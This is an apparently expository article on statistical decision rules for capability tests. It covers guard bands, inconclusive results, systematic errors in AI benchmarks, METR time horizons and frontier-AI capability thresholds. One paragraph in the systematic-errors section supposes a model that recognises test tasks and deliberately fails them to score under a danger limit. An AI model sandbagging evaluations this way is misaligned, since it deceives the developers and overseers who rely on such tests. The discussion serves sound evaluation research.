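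The three readings agree only if the prior is flat and every false accept is equally harmful, however small the shortfall. A tester who knows that similar systems have mostly fallen short needs a higher score to bring p down to 5%, but the confidence bound does not change. If the losses from false accepts and false rejects grow in proportion to the distance from the cutoff, loss ratios of 9, 19 and 99 require a k of only 0.86, 1.14 and 1.72, because the false accepts that a wider margin would prevent are mostly systems just short of the cutoff.

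Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act lets providers decide how much of the range of plausible performance should lie above the acceptance threshold, so providers can choose k themselves.

### What the margin did to factory decisions

Jiang and Yang applied the rule to their 880 factory dimensions. Of the 582 whose measurements looked normally distributed, 291 had passed the plain cutoff of 1.33. Of these, 24 no longer passed at a cost ratio of 10, and 46 at a ratio of 50. Jiang and Yang estimated that the margin reduced the total expected loss by 46% at the lower ratio and 83% at the higher one. For the other 298 dimensions, they estimated reductions of 62% and 90%.

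These percentages are not evidence that the margin would have saved a factory money. Jiang and Yang calculate the expected loss from the same probabilities that decide which dimensions pass, so if those probabilities are wrong, the calculated savings are wrong too. For each dimension, the rule selects the decision with the lower expected loss, so the calculated total cannot rise.

The totals are more useful for seeing how many adequate dimensions the margin rejects. They imply that about 6.8 of the dimensions the plain rule accepted in the normal group should be inadequate. A cost ratio of 10 removes 24 of the accepted dimensions, of which about 5.4 should be inadequate and 18.6 adequate. Raising the ratio to 50 removes another 22, of which only about 1.2 should be inadequate. That increase is worthwhile if a false accept really costs 50 times as much as a false reject, but not if someone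 chose 50 just to be on the safe side.

With 32 parts and a cost ratio of 50, Jiang and Yang's formula raises the pass mark for a requirement of 1.33 to about 1.81. This strict margin makes the requirement harder to meet than the next customary cutoff, 1.67, applied without a margin. Jiang and Yang nevertheless describe the affected dimensions as lying in a narrow region around the cutoff.

The simulated savings are even larger, exceeding 90% for cost ratios of 20 and above. But the simulated process probably had a true Cpk of 1.32, just below the cutoff, instead of the stated 1.33. Refusing such a process is always correct, so the table includes the benefit of a margin but not the cost of refusing adequate processes. At a true Cpk of 1.34 and a cost ratio of 10, the margin would refuse an adequate process more than 90% of the time, compared with just over half the time under the plain rule.

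Another simulation used skewed measurements. The plain rule accepted 99% of samples, the margin rule 94%, and a version that estimates p by bootstrap 91%. The printed losses count every acceptance as a false accept and every rejection as a false reject. Accepting and rejecting the same process cannot both be errors, so this comparison does not show whether the margin helped.

Jiang and Yang try to improve the probability itself with a learned risk model. The model converts the p calculated above to log-odds and adds a weighted sum of other features, such as the skewness of the measurements and the position of the mean between the limits. It produces a risk score from 0 to 100, and engineers investigate the dimensions with middling scores. One dimension with an estimated Cpk of 1.63 scored 12 and was sent for investigation, although it clears 1.33 easily.

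On real data, simpler methods did about as well as the model or better. The average squared error of the model's probabilities was 0.077, against 0.068 when Jiang and Yang only rescaled the original probabilities to fit the training data. In a separate comparison, the model's error was 0.066, against 0.062 for ordinary logistic regression.

### Who bears the doubt

A margin shifts the acceptance curve sideways without making the test more informative. The point of 50% acceptance moves from the cutoff to the pass mark, and the uncertain zone moves with it. With 100 tasks and an 80% requirement, the zone now runs from 80% to about 91%. A system with a true success rate of exactly 80% meets the requirement but fails the test about 95% of the time.

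The drawback is greatest for systems given small tests. This table gives exact probabilities of passing when the tester sets the lowest pass mark that a system at 80% would reach at most 5% of the time.

| Tasks | Pass mark | System at 80% | System at 85% | System at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| 100 | 87 | 5% | 35% | 88% |
| 400 | 334 | 4% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 1,600 | 1,307 | 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

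If a supplier can run only 25 tasks, its system needs a true success rate of about 98.6% to pass 95% of the time, even though the buyer asked for 80%.

Defenders of margins can reply that this is the purpose. Every test leaves some doubt, and someone has to bear it. The plain rule splits it evenly at the cutoff, whereas a margin puts the burden of proof on the supplier, who can reduce the doubt by paying for a larger test. The margin also removes a supplier's incentive to choose a tiny test. Under the plain rule, a 78% system passes 52% of the time on 25 tasks but 18% of the time on 400. With the margin, its chance of passing on 25 tasks is under 2%.

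This reply is convincing when the supplier can get more data and the requirement protects people who can't test the product themselves. It is weaker when tasks are scarce, as fatal crashes are for driverless cars, because then no supplier can shrink the margin by collecting more data. It also fails if the requirement already includes a margin. A buyer who needs 75% and writes 80% to be safe has added one margin, and a tester who then insists on 87 out of 100 adds a second. The laboratory company Kiwa makes an exception here and adds no guard band when a standard test method already has one built into its limit.

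### How measurement laboratories decide

Laboratories face the same choice when they certify that an item is within a limit, with the standard uncertainty of the measurement in place of the standard error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a JCGM guide republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes *simple acceptance*, which compares the reading directly with the limit, from rules with guard bands. *Guarded acceptance* moves the pass mark inside the limit, as in the margin rule above. *Guarded rejection* moves it outside, so the laboratory rejects an item only when the reading is clearly beyond the limit. This corresponds to a negative k and suits cases where the party claiming a violation should have to prove it.

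Guard bands need not be strict. In the guide's resistor example, the factory sets its guard band at half a standard uncertainty (k = 0.5), so a resistor exactly at the limit still passes 31% of the time. The ISO/IEC edition of the guide (2012) presents the choice of acceptance limits as a balance between the consumer's risk of receiving bad items and the producer's risk of having good ones rejected.

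TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, calls simple acceptance *shared risk* and warns that the risk of a false accept may be as high as 50% for a reading at the limit. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, argues that simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own. The acceptance curve shows one reason to agree. The rule "pass if the reading is within the limit" doesn't restrict how uncertain the reading may be, so a laboratory with a very poor instrument could fully comply with it.

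International guidance permits both approaches. In 2019, ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, replaced its 2009 guidance with *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity*. According to Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules*, the older edition mainly presented guard bands, and the newer one describes simple acceptance more clearly alongside them. The newer edition's preamble, reproduced in a talk by Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission, states that no single decision rule can cover every kind of test.

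Under ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking the dimensions of manufactured parts, a supplier who wants to prove that a part conforms must subtract the measurement uncertainty from the permitted range, while a customer who wants to prove that it does not conform must add the uncertainty to that range. A reading closer to a limit than the measurement uncertainty therefore proves neither claim.

Some AI testers have borrowed these ideas. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) tested models that work out a phone's location in a mine from the magnetic field. When they returned to one mine after 34 months, they could reach only 42 of the 95 locations the models had learned. A model guessing at random would choose one of the 53 unreachable locations about 56% of the time. They set the highest acceptable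 rate of such errors at half that, 28%, and call the gap between the two rates a guard band. Unlike a margin of k standard errors, this gap doesn't shrink as testers collect more data. It specifies how much better than chance a model should be, but doesn't control the risk from a small test.

### Inconclusive results

A tester can require a score to be above the cutoff by some margin to count as a pass, and below it by the same margin to count as a failure. Scores in between are *inconclusive*. On 100 tasks with an 80% cutoff and k = 1.645, a score of 87 or more is a pass, 73 or less is a failure, and 74 to 86 is inconclusive. A system with a true success rate of exactly 80% gets an inconclusive result about 90% of the time, and a system at 75% or 85% does about 65% of the time.

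The third verdict still leaves borderline cases, because there are now two boundaries instead of one. A system at about 86.5% is equally likely to pass or get an inconclusive result. But crossing either boundary changes less than crossing the old one did. Under the plain rule, a system at the cutoff that is tested twice passes one test and fails the other about half the time. With three verdicts, this happens only about 0.5% of the time.

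After an inconclusive result, somebody still has to decide what to do with the system. If every inconclusive system is refused, the procedure is the same as guarded acceptance, and if every one is approved, it is the same as guarded rejection. The British Standards Institution's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* recognises inconclusive results but explicitly gives no rules for acting on them. A contract that adopts such a standard therefore needs a clause that sets those rules, preferably one that both sides sign before they see a score.

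Kiwa avoids a third verdict by printing "Accepted*" for less certain passes. It does not mark uncertain failures, so a customer whose product narrowly failed gets the same verdict as one whose product was far outside the limit.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that when an AI agent rewrites its own prompts, tools or memory, the update should be accepted, rejected or judged inconclusive. An update is accepted only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement clears a minimum set in advance. The old version stays in use if the update is rejected or inconclusive, but Lonkar wants these two outcomes recorded separately because the difference matters for later development and for assessing the resources used in testing. A larger test could be worthwhile for an update that might be good, but not for one that is clearly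 worse.

This caution means the procedure needs a lot of data to accept good updates. In one of Lonkar's simulations, with 5,000 observations per measure, it accepted only 53% of the truly better updates, even though their improvement was five times the required minimum. With 20,000 observations, it accepted them all. The procedure needs some of that data to allow for errors in the automated grader and for a long series of updates.

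Testers can run more tasks after an inconclusive result, but each extra check gives a system at the cutoff another chance to pass. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks, adds another 100 if the result is inconclusive, and applies the same k of 1.645 to the combined score. A system exactly at the cutoff then passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%. With up to four additions, it passes about 13% of the time. Lonkar therefore allows further sampling only if the tester planned it beforehand or uses a method designed for repeated checks, such as Wald's sequential test.

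The default for inconclusive results matters most when more data are not available in time. If the limit is half of 45 hard problems, a model would have to solve 16 or fewer to clear a 5% margin. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21, so its result would be inconclusive, and a company that applies safeguards anyway is erring on the side of caution. For an ordinary product, a buyer might instead approve a limited trial, which keeps the possible loss small and produces more evidence.

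### A worked case: 35 correct out of 42

Albertini and colleagues evaluated a deck-space system that had to be acceptably accurate on at least 70% of images. It succeeded on 35 of 42, or 83%. Bootstrapping gave a 95% confidence interval from 71.4% to 92.9%, and their adapted capability index was 1.12. The index equals 1 when the lower end of the interval equals the requirement, so requiring an index of at least 1 is a margin rule with k of about 1.96. They concluded that the system "can be considered for deployment", with continued monitoring because the safety margin was thin.

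The interval makes the margin above the 70% requirement look larger than it was. Every resampled score on 42 images is a whole number of correct images, so the lower end of 71.4% is 30 correct. One fewer would be 69.0%, which is below the requirement. The Wilson interval, another standard method, calculates the standard error at each end of the interval as if that end were the system's true rate. It runs from 69.4% to 91.7%, which includes 70%, so the same 42 results are inconclusive by that method.

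The exact binomial probability explains the disagreement. A system that truly succeeds on 70% of images would get at least 35 of 42 right 3.8% of the time, which is below the 5% allowed by k = 1.645 but above the 2.5% allowed by k = 1.96. With one more correct answer, the probability would have been 1.5%, which satisfies both standards.

Comparing how bad the two possible errors would be gives a more direct answer than choosing between two conventional percentages. With a flat prior, the chance that the system's true rate is below 70% is about 3.1%, so accepting it is the better choice unless a false accept would be more than about 31 times as bad as a false reject. The software helps to plan cargo space, and people on the platform can see the deck, so a lower ratio seems plausible and deployment was a reasonable decision. The same 35 out of 42 might not be enough for a system whose errors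 could injure someone.

A larger test could have settled the matter. If the true rate is 83%, testing about 130 new images would give the system a 95% chance of clearing the stricter margin. Those images could also come from monitoring after deployment, but only if experts keep working out the acceptable range for each one by hand, as they did for the first 42.

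## Errors that more test data do not remove

A margin of k standard errors allows for random sampling error, so it shrinks as the test grows. A *systematic error* pushes the estimate in the same direction in every repetition, and adding tasks does not reduce it. Near the cutoff, a small test gives unstable decisions, while a large test with a systematic error can give the same wrong decision every time.

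### The shifted 50% point

Write b for the systematic error, positive if the test overstates capability and negative if it understates it. The estimate now varies around θ + b instead of θ, so the acceptance curve becomes

$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta + b - c}{SE}\right)$$

A system has a 50% chance of passing when its true success rate θ equals c − b, where c is the cutoff and b is the test's bias (the average measured rate minus the true rate). If a test understates success by 3 percentage points and the cutoff is 80%, a system needs a true success rate of 83% for an even chance of passing. Adding tasks makes the chance of passing rise more steeply with the true success rate, but the rise stays centered on 83% instead of 80%.

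The table shows normal approximations for a system that truly solves 82% of tasks and should therefore pass.

| Tasks | Passes an accurate test | Passes a test that understates by 3 points | Two understating tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 40% | 52% |
| 10,000 | practically always | 0.7% | 99% |

With an 80% cutoff and enough tasks, a test that understates success rates by 3 points rejects almost every system whose true rate is between 80% and 83%, and one that overstates them by 3 points accepts almost every system between 77% and 80%. Repeating the test or bootstrapping its results doesn't reveal the error, because all the results contain it.

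The typical size of the total error is the square root of b² + SE², where b is the error that more tasks do not remove and SE is the standard error. If b is 3 points, a test with 178 tasks, which also has a standard error of 3 points, has a total error of 4.2 points. Increasing the number of tasks to 10,000 only reduces the total to just over 3 points. Beyond a few hundred tasks, a tester who suspects an error of this size would do better to look for its cause than to add tasks, for example by having experts regrade some of the answers.

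Margins can become less protective as the test grows. Suppose a test overstates success by 3 percentage points, and the tester requires a score 1.645 standard errors above the 80% cutoff. A system that truly solves 78% of tasks averages 81% on this test. With 100 tasks, the pass mark is 86.6%, and the system passes about 8% of the time. With 10,000 tasks, the pass mark falls to 80.7%, and the system passes about 81% of the time. The small test's margin happened to be wide enough to cover the systematic error as well. A tester with a large test needs to add a fixed allowance for the largest plausible systematic error, based on knowledge of the test, because that error can't be estimated from the scores.

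### How many independent results a test contains

The number of observations can make a test look more informative than it is. Suppose n results come in groups of m, and any two results in the same group have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the scores in one group has a variance of mσ² from the individual scores, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. That is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent scores, so the test is worth only

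$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. The denominator is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish's work on survey sampling.

Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that even a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group gives a design effect of 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. A test of 100 tasks in ten groups of 10 therefore gives only as much information as 53 independent tasks. At the 80% cutoff, this raises the half-width of the uncertain zone from 6.6 to 9.1 points. With four groups of 25, the test is equivalent to 29 independent tasks and the half-width is about 12 points.

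Adding more paraphrases of the same templates soon stops helping. As the number of paraphrases per template grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of templates divided by the correlation ρ. Ten templates with a correlation of 0.1 are worth at most 100 independent tasks, even with a million paraphrases of each. An unlucky choice of templates therefore acts like a systematic error when the only new test data are paraphrases.

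The right sample size isn't always obvious. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who describes a science test with 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 answers to each question from one trained model. The sample size could be 1,500 for a claim about answers to these questions, 150 for a claim about similar questions, or 3 for a claim about other sciences, and it is 1 for a claim about the training method.

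Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older language model, shows how a count of prompts can be confused with a count of responses. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the card reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five, the rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

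### More runs on the same tasks

Repeated runs on one question also form a group. In Miller's worked example, a third of the variance comes from the choice of question, so the correlation between two answers to the same question is one third. At that correlation, repeated runs on one question, however many, can't give more information than single runs on three independent questions. The table gives the half-width of the uncertain zone for this example with 100 questions and a cutoff of 50%.

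| Runs per question | For these 100 questions | For all similar questions | If the tester treats every run as a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 points | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.7 | 0 |

More runs can make the zone for the fixed questions as narrow as the tester likes, but the zone for the wider class stops shrinking at 4.7 points, because repeating the same questions gives no information about those the tester didn't ask. A tester who counts ten runs of the same question as ten different questions will calculate a zone half as wide as the real one.

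Repeated runs often help even less with real models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repetition on a set of coding problems could narrow the intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. The limit in Miller's example is 42%. The gain is smaller when a model tends to solve a given problem every time or never. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems on software tasks, typically runs each system eight times per task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that in 83% of these sets of runs, every run had the same result. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent.

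In a NIST report, Keller and colleagues distinguished benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and applied the distinction to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes random variation in which questions were selected for the test.

Separating luck in which questions a test includes from a model's inconsistency on each question shows whether new questions or repeated runs would help more. NIST describes two parts of a reasoning benchmark on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently, but their success varied more from question to question. Writing new questions would therefore help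 more with the table problems, while repeated runs would help more with the logic problems.

Even the wider interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the benchmark's questions resemble the work the requirement covers. If the questions are easier, the difference causes a systematic error that neither interval accounts for.

### Where systematic errors in AI tests come from

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through the prompt, tools, supporting software and computing budget. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR showed in 2024 that on some tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an audit of 4,766 papers by Gringras and Salahshoor, who found that the median paper's test conditions were 10.85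 points behind the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Publication delays and limited access to models may account for some of that gap, so it doesn't directly measure b. The effect of elicitation may also depend on what the test measures. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also cites a study of 62,808 test results in which changing the supporting software had little effect on safety scores when the question format stayed the same.

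Weak elicitation causes false rejects when a model must meet a minimum requirement, which the supplier has a strong reason to investigate, but it causes false accepts when the test is for a dangerous capability. If the limit is 50% of attack tasks and a model can truly solve 53%, a test that understates this by 5 points will give an average score of 48%, and a test with 10,000 tasks will clear the model practically every time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its results, obtained with one simple software set-up, as a lower bound on what models can do with more computing. A lower bound can show that a model is over a danger limit, but not that it is under one.

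Models can also score too high because the test's questions and answers were in their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for this by giving models a few examples from a test and letting them continue the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the other problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The paper proposes an adjusted score that marks every leaked problem wrong, which would give ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base at most 4% on HumanEval. This score may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them.

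A little leaked test material can raise scores a lot. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers deliberately added a mathematics test to the training data of small models, with up to 344 million parameters. They estimated by extrapolation that a model trained on data containing a single copy of the test did better than a model trained on clean data could with unlimited computing. Much larger models could respond differently. Secret test questions help, and according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a private test set prevents only one cause of inflated scores. An AI agent that can search the web may find answers during the test.

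A gap between a model's results on public and private tasks does not prove that the public tasks leaked into its training data. METR (2026) estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and almost all of the gap came from a few optimisation problems, which this model is generally good at.

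Faulty scoring can push a result either way. If a grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones, the systematic error is

$$b = (1-\theta)\,a - \theta\,r$$

If a grader catches every wrong answer but rejects 4% of right ones, a system that answers 82% of questions correctly will score 3.3 points too low, enough to make the system fail a large test. When the grader is itself a language model, asking it several times removes little of the error, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each answer ten times. The ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones, depending on the model. For the most repetitive model, no number of ratings could be equivalent to more than 1.13 independent ones.

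When a model behaves differently because it detects a test, the resulting error depends on both the model and the test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of attack tasks, but recognises 30% of the test tasks as artificial and fails those on purpose. If the recognised tasks are as hard as the rest, it scores 42%, which is below a limit of 50%. With ten times as many tasks of the same kind, the score would still be about 42%. To find the error, the tester has to change the conditions, for example by making the tasks harder to distinguish from real use and checking whether the score rises.

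### The case of time horizons

METR's time horizons depend on rough estimates of how long each task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian explain that about four software engineers typically attempted each task, and that METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR relied on an expert's estimate. METR found that 80% of individual attempt times were within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates were within a factor of 4.

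METR's main analysis treats the human times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included their uncertainty and found that the confidence intervals widened by 14%. But ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could correspond to a true one of 4.3 hours or 23 hours.

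The two results differ so much because independent errors largely cancel. If one task's time is too long and another's is too short, their effects on the horizon partly offset each other, and adding tasks reduces the remaining error. But if the people METR hired were all faster than the engineers readers have in mind, every task's time is too short, and adding tasks timed by the same people doesn't reduce that error.

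These errors affect trends in horizons less than the horizons themselves. The *doubling time*, which is how long it takes for the horizons of new models to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that halves the length of every task halves every model's horizon but leaves the ratio between any two models' horizons unchanged. It can still change whether a horizon falls above or below a fixed cutoff. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this and asked METR for the data.

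The direction of the real error is unclear. METR leaves out failed attempts, though people who gave up might have finished with more time. Accounting for those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also notes that the longest recorded task times are probably overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data usually are. One correction for this noise would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%. The two corrections are similar in size, but they may not cancel, because the second could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, according to METR.

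The choice of curve can also cause errors. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. When they allowed the line to bend, the horizons of some older models moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals account for chance in which tasks METR included, but they are calculated on the assumption that the line is straight.

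### What a finite test can certify

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove which claims about a whole class of tasks a finite test can support. They assume the tester knows the class, can ask the system anything, and sees only how well it responds.

If the tester draws tasks at random from one kind of work, the average score approaches the system's true capability on that work as the number of tasks grows, regardless of how the system works. But the system may perform differently on other work. A system that must perform well in m different environments, such as the branches of a company, may need a separate test in each. To estimate every success rate to within ε, the tester then needs a total number of tasks proportional to m/ε².

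When the environments have tasks in common, one test can serve them all. The tester draws tasks from a single mixture and weights each result differently for each environment. If spreadsheet tasks make up 10% of the mixture and 30% of the work at one branch, each of them gets a weight of 3 in that branch's estimate. To get every estimate within ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of tasks needed is at most proportional to

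$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where V measures how badly the best single mixture covers the most poorly covered environment. V is zero if all environments are identical and m − 1 if they have no tasks in common. For a fixed V and a δ of 5%, going from 10 environments to 1,000 doesn't quite double this bound, while separate tests would require 100 times as many tasks. Wu and colleagues also proved that some dependence on log m is unavoidable. They proved the same for V, but only under a condition on how the tester draws tasks.

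Claims that a system follows a rule without exception are much harder to certify. Suppose the possible inputs are all strings of 40 binary digits, about 1.1 trillion of them. One program is flawless, and another fails on 1,001 consecutive inputs starting at a random place. A tester who tries 270 million inputs has less than a 25% chance of hitting a failure. Otherwise, both programs pass every test and the tester can't tell them apart. Any estimate of the number of failures must then be wrong by more than 500 for at least one of them. The faulty program can be simple, since it needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the bad range. Wu and colleagues prove the general version of this result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic operations. They expect it to extend to neural networks but don't prove that.

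This result matters when a program must never fail, especially where an attacker might search for the bad inputs. It doesn't affect a requirement like "at least 80% of tasks", because the faulty program fails on only about one input in a billion.

Even a claim that a program is right on every input can be tested if the tester knows enough about how the program works. Suppose the tester knows that the program computes a *parity*, which is whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd or even, but doesn't know which digits it uses. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a program that uses the wrong digits would pass ten random tests only about once in a thousand tries. A tester who sees the program pass thirty can be almost certain that it is right on all 1.1 trillion inputs.

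## Capability thresholds for frontier AI models

Several AI companies have promised to add stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to publish such frameworks. A *capability threshold* is the level of capability that requires stronger safeguards. It works like the maximum requirements described earlier. A model below it can proceed with ordinary safeguards, and a false accept is a model whose safeguards are too weak for what it can do.

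Most of these thresholds are described in words. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Nobody can test that directly, so developers use substitutes, such as sets of biology questions or, for autonomy, the 45 programming problems mentioned earlier. The acceptance curve shows how reliably a score falls on the correct side of a test's cutoff, but not whether that cutoff corresponds to the description in the policy.

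Anthropic originally specified its tests in advance. In October 2024 it began to require an argument that each model is "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic had also planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own, but decided that this ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify stronger safeguards. Under the October 2024 version, reaching that level would instead prompt further testing and speed up work on those safeguards. By that judgment, even a perfectly accurate test of the original cutoff would have triggered the safeguards too early.

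### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It gives biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

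Sampling error, which creates the uncertain zone of an acceptance curve, explains little of the doubt about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a model answers 95% of biology questions correctly and the cutoff is 80%, 100 questions are enough to show that it is above the cutoff. The doubt is about *validity*, which is whether the test measures the capability that the threshold describes. Someone who answers every question correctly might still lack the practical skill to grow or handle a pathogen. If so, quick tests like this one overstate the danger, and more questions of the same kind will not show by how much.

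Vague wording in a threshold can make a pass/fail decision unreliable even when the model's true capability is known. Suppose a perfect trial found that a model raises the share of beginners who complete a laboratory procedure from 10% to 15%. Two careful readers could accept that result and still disagree about whether the model meets a threshold of "significantly" helping beginners.

Sampling error matters in laboratory trials because they involve people and are expensive. Suppose that 10% of beginners succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one. With 100 people in each group, the difference has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a conventional significance test would detect this doubling only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 200 people per group.

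A larger trial usually takes longer, which adds another source of error because newer models may be more capable by the time it ends. The length of software task that leading models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the newest models at the end of a six-month study can handle tasks about three times as long as the newest models could at its start. Biological skills may improve at a different rate, but the problem is the same. A finding of serious danger probably still applies to later models, since they are usually more capable, but a finding of little danger applies only to the model in the study.

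### Twice the normal pace

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, and by November 2026 the best available estimate was almost exactly equal to it. The threshold covers two situations. In the first, models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace would turn a ninefold annual increase in effective computing power into an 81-fold increase.

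METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal information to assess how much AI R&D had sped up at the company. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report the result as about twice the historical pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. Because this is a ratio, the natural midpoint of that range is the square root of 1.3 × 3, or about 1.97. If METR's uncertainty is roughly symmetric around that midpoint, the chance that the true pace has at least doubled is close to one half.

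People who read the evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The estimate is compatible with either view. METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders face even more uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

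The wording of the threshold could also decide the result either way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. If AI tools were already speeding up research by then, the comparison rate is too high for Anthropic's definition, and the true ratio is above 2. But METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone, so a threshold that counted only AI's contribution would probably not have been met. Anthropic's rule uses the total pace and requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

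Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. In April it clarified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes make the rule clearer, but when an estimate is this close to a cutoff, a small change in wording can reverse the decision as easily as a new sample can. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell a clarification from a convenient adjustment, though Anthropic publishes a record of every change, so they can at least check what changed.

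### Buffers and warning levels

Developers can allow for some of this doubt with a margin, like the k standard errors a cautious tester adds to a cutoff. Anthropic's first policy included a fixed buffer equal to a sixfold increase in the scale of a model. The buffer was meant to catch a model before further training took it over the threshold, so it covered growth between tests more than error within a test. Anthropic found that it could not make the buffer work. The tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and the company's methods could not predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Since October 2024, Anthropic has required only informal estimates of how further development will affect a model's capabilities.

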